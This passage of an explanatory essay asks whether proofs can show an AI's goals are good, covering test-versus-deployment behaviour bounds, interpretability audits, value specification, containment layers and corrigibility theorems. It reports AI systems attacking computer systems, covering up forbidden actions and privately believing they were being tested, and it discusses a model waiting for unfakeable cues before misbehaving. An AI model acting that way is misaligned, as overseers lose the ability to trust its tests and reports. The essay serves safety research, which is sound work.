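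Misbehaviour outside the tests does not show what an agent's goal is either. Santos-Grueiro describes a simulated world where an agent must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the later ones. One agent always avoids the lava. Another navigates by the guardrails and blunders when they are missing. A third is trying to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees guardrails nearly everywhere and a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. All three behave well with guardrails. Without them, the second can end up in the lava through incompetence and the third because of its goal.

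The same paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. If both are equally common, and the model's observations carry I units of information about which one it is in, then the probability of any given action can differ between them by at most

√(2I)

where I is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A clue that lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, which limits the difference to about 10 percentage points. If the model had no clue at all, it would behave the same way on average in tests as in use. Realistic tests are therefore valuable. But a model could also wait for something that testers can't easily fake, such as months of consistent news, and a limit on average behaviour permits very bad behaviour in rare situations.

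Some research supports drawing conclusions about untested situations. Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about its constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act), and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved its results on alignment tests very different from that material. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective than only showing it good behaviour. These results make it more plausible that training can give a model a general disposition and not just a set of habits, but they still come from tests.

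### Reading goals from a network's internals

Interpretability researchers hope to avoid the limits of behavioural evidence by looking inside the network. If they understood how the weights produce behaviour, they might see that policy B contains a check on the date without waiting until 2027.

Two leading groups no longer have full understanding of this kind as their main short-term aim. Nanda and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems by December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly worked towards a complete account of how networks function, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on research that could help with safety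 immediately or within about 18 months.

Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

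Anthropic's researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description in English. The other reconstructs the numbers from that description. Both receive a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods.

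The confirmation matters because the training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the numbers, and does not directly reward true ones. A misleading sentence could work as long as both copies used it in the same way. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

Other interpretability methods have produced convincing results where there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports that several popular interpretability methods likewise give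 plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network has no goals, so a method that finds a goal there can't be trusted to find one in Claude. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

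Even if that is right, knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of knowing what the whole network is disposed to bring about. In the work on compact proofs, the unexplained part of the weights weakened the theorems even though the networks had only one layer. Thoughts also differ from goals, since a correct translation might show that a model is considering a lie now, but a goal includes what the model would do next year with more power. Evidence from a model's internals can make the goal premise more or less likely and can reveal misbehavior, but nobody can yet turn it into a theorem about a language model's goals.

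### Whether the goal is good

Even if researchers could read a model's goal perfectly from its weights, they would still need the value premise, which no collection of facts implies. David Hume observed in 1739 that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is. Suppose a proof concludes that a goal g is good from premises that describe what people choose, say and feel but never mention goodness. Replacing "good" with "bad" in every step would give an equally valid proof that g is bad. A proof that g is good therefore needs at least one premise about what is good.

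In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies Hume's point to training data. When a person picks one answer over another, the reason may be a moral conviction, a passing mood, a misunderstanding or a wish to fit in. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and collecting more choices doesn't show which of them reflect what is right.

People also disagree about what is good, and some philosophers think that some of these disagreements have no correct resolution. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he is right, some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as others, which violates the completeness axiom of utility theory. Suppose three policies for moderating a website score 9, 6 and 2 for freedom of expression and 2, 6 and 9 for safety. No policy is better than another on both counts. Software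 can keep the two scores separate, but to choose a policy it has to trade one value off against the other, and on Berlin's view no trade-off is the correct one.

Spizzirri adds that the meaning of a value can change as AI changes the world. A developer might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as the user saying yes, before it does anything important. Years later, users may be so attached to the assistant that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant would still be following the rule, but people would no longer be sure that a yes is consent in the sense they care about. The rule doesn't distinguish between the two because nobody had needed to when it was written.

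These three problems make up what Spizzirri calls the specification trap. Each problem has known remedies, but they depend on conditions that another of the problems rules out. For instance, collecting richer data about choices is supposed to reveal what people value, but the data will reflect values that conflict. Keeping several objectives separate is supposed to respect those conflicts, but what the objectives mean may change. Spizzirri admits that this does not prove every possible remedy will fail.

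Spizzirri objects only to specifications that people stop revising in response to what happens, though a fixed one is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor. This matters for formal verification because a theorem always concerns one fixed specification. Developers can revise the specification and prove that the system meets the new version, as they do when software changes, but a proof cannot show that the revision is an improvement. If an assistant has shaped what its users approve of, revising the specification to match their approval could make it worse.

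The argument is strongest against a complete formal account of good values and much weaker against particular prohibitions. Berlin's view is compatible with a rule that a system must never choose an option that is worse than another in every respect. People who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that an AI should not start an epidemic. But a model that avoids a short list of disasters may still have bad goals.

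### Limiting effects instead

One reply is that developers don't need to know a model's goals if they can limit what it does. The theorems about containment layers hold whatever action the model chooses, so they assume nothing about its goals. The only value judgment they assume is that certain effects, such as losing more than $1,000 a day, are bad enough to prevent.

A containment layer works when people can list the dangerous effects and control the software through which every route to those effects passes, as with payments, deleted files and network access. It works less well as a system becomes more useful. A model that advises a government or designs its own successor has most of its influence through advice and designs that people want it to produce, and a containment layer cannot check whether these are honest. Developers who want such advice or designs have to rely to some extent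 on the model's goals, or on people or other models that can check its work.

### Proving that a system accepts correction

Another reply is to prove something narrower than goodness. A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not try to get the switch pressed, and build only successors that also shut down when asked. It should otherwise carry out its task.

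These requirements avoid many disputes about values, because people who disagree about what an AI should do can agree that they should be able to stop it. The requirements are also hard to combine with an ordinary objective, since an agent that is switched off can't complete its task. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts the incentive to resist correction and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but in a hostile universe something might be strong enough to break the layer.

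Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with a game that lasts one round. The agent can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off, or switch itself off. It receives five separate scores:

| Score | What it rewards | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Waiting for the person | −1 or 1 |
| U₂, switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 |
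| U₃, truthfulness | Saying only true things | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, caution | Keeping future options open | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, usefulness | Doing the task well | −B to B |

The agent maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough to keep the task from outweighing safety. One of the conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises U₁ from −1 to 1, which adds 14 to the total. The most that acting could gain is 8 from truthfulness, 3 from caution and 2 from usefulness, or 13 altogether. Acting can't gain anything from U₂, because in Nayebi's theorem waiting leaves it at 0, its highest value. The agent therefore does better by waiting. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in this game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids closing off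 options and only then pursues the task.

A second theorem allows for errors. Suppose the agent has learned its scores from data, and its estimate of the total is never wrong by more than ε_model. Suppose also that its plan comes within ε_ctrl of the best possible total. Then the probability that it fails to wait, lies or closes off options is at most

C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is about 2.3 (taking another constant in the theorem, c_min, to be −1). If both errors are 0.01, the limit on the probability of failure is about 12%. A further theorem extends the approach to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

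All these results assume that the agent maximises the five scores, exactly or nearly. This is a goal premise, and the results do not show that a particular trained network satisfies it. The second theorem requires the learned total to be accurate in every possible history of the game, including those that never came up in training. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising from them. That is fair, but the challenge is also to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

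The gap would be smaller for an agent built as ordinary code that calculates the five scores for each option and picks the highest total, because engineers could verify that code. But in a system as capable as a modern language model, trained networks would have to estimate the scores and predict the results of each option, and engineers would again have to assume that the networks are accurate.

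Corrigibility does not imply good results either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average, or do good on average without being corrigible. To show that the five-score agent does no harm on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions. Switching the agent off must not itself be harmful on average, and the person must be vigilant, meaning that they switch it off whenever the available information suggests that this is better than letting it act. An honest agent makes vigilance easier, but the person must still understand the information, which may be difficult if the agent plans better than people do. The person must also want good outcomes, because an AI that obeys a bad overseer is still corrigible.

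This reply therefore removes much of the value premise but leaves the goal premise in place. It also gives developers a simpler disposition to look for than "good values", which should make the goal premise easier to investigate.

### Confidence without a guarantee

In a 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that mathematical proofs can improve a system's security, safety or "friendliness" but don't guarantee them. On this view, the lack of a guarantee is no reason to give up on proofs, because other methods don't provide one either.

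Cryptography has a well-known example of the difference. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that recovering messages from a certain encryption scheme is as hard as factoring a large number n. But the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can get chosen messages decrypted. Such an attacker picks a number r, computes the remainder when r² is divided by n, and has it decrypted. The result is a number s whose square has the same remainder. About half the time, s is neither r nor n − r, and then the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is a factor of n, which breaks the scheme. Rabin's proof still gave users good reason to trust the scheme against attackers who could only intercept messages.

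Muehlhauser's point holds for most proofs engineers write. Checking the argument that Signal's code protects its users removes a lot of doubt, because it has millions of steps and any of them could have been wrong, whereas the argument that a model's goals are good has only one step, which nobody doubted. Someone who is 70% confident in the goal premise and 90% confident in the value premise should, by the union bound, be at least 60% confident in the conclusion. Having Lean check the theorem at the start of this section would not raise that figure.

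Proofs can still help when they bear on one of the premises. A theorem about how part of a network computes its output could support a claim about what the model is disposed to do, and verified monitoring software could make records of the model's behaviour more trustworthy. Nayebi's theorems help at an earlier stage by identifying an objective that would make an agent accept correction, if training could reliably give the agent that objective.
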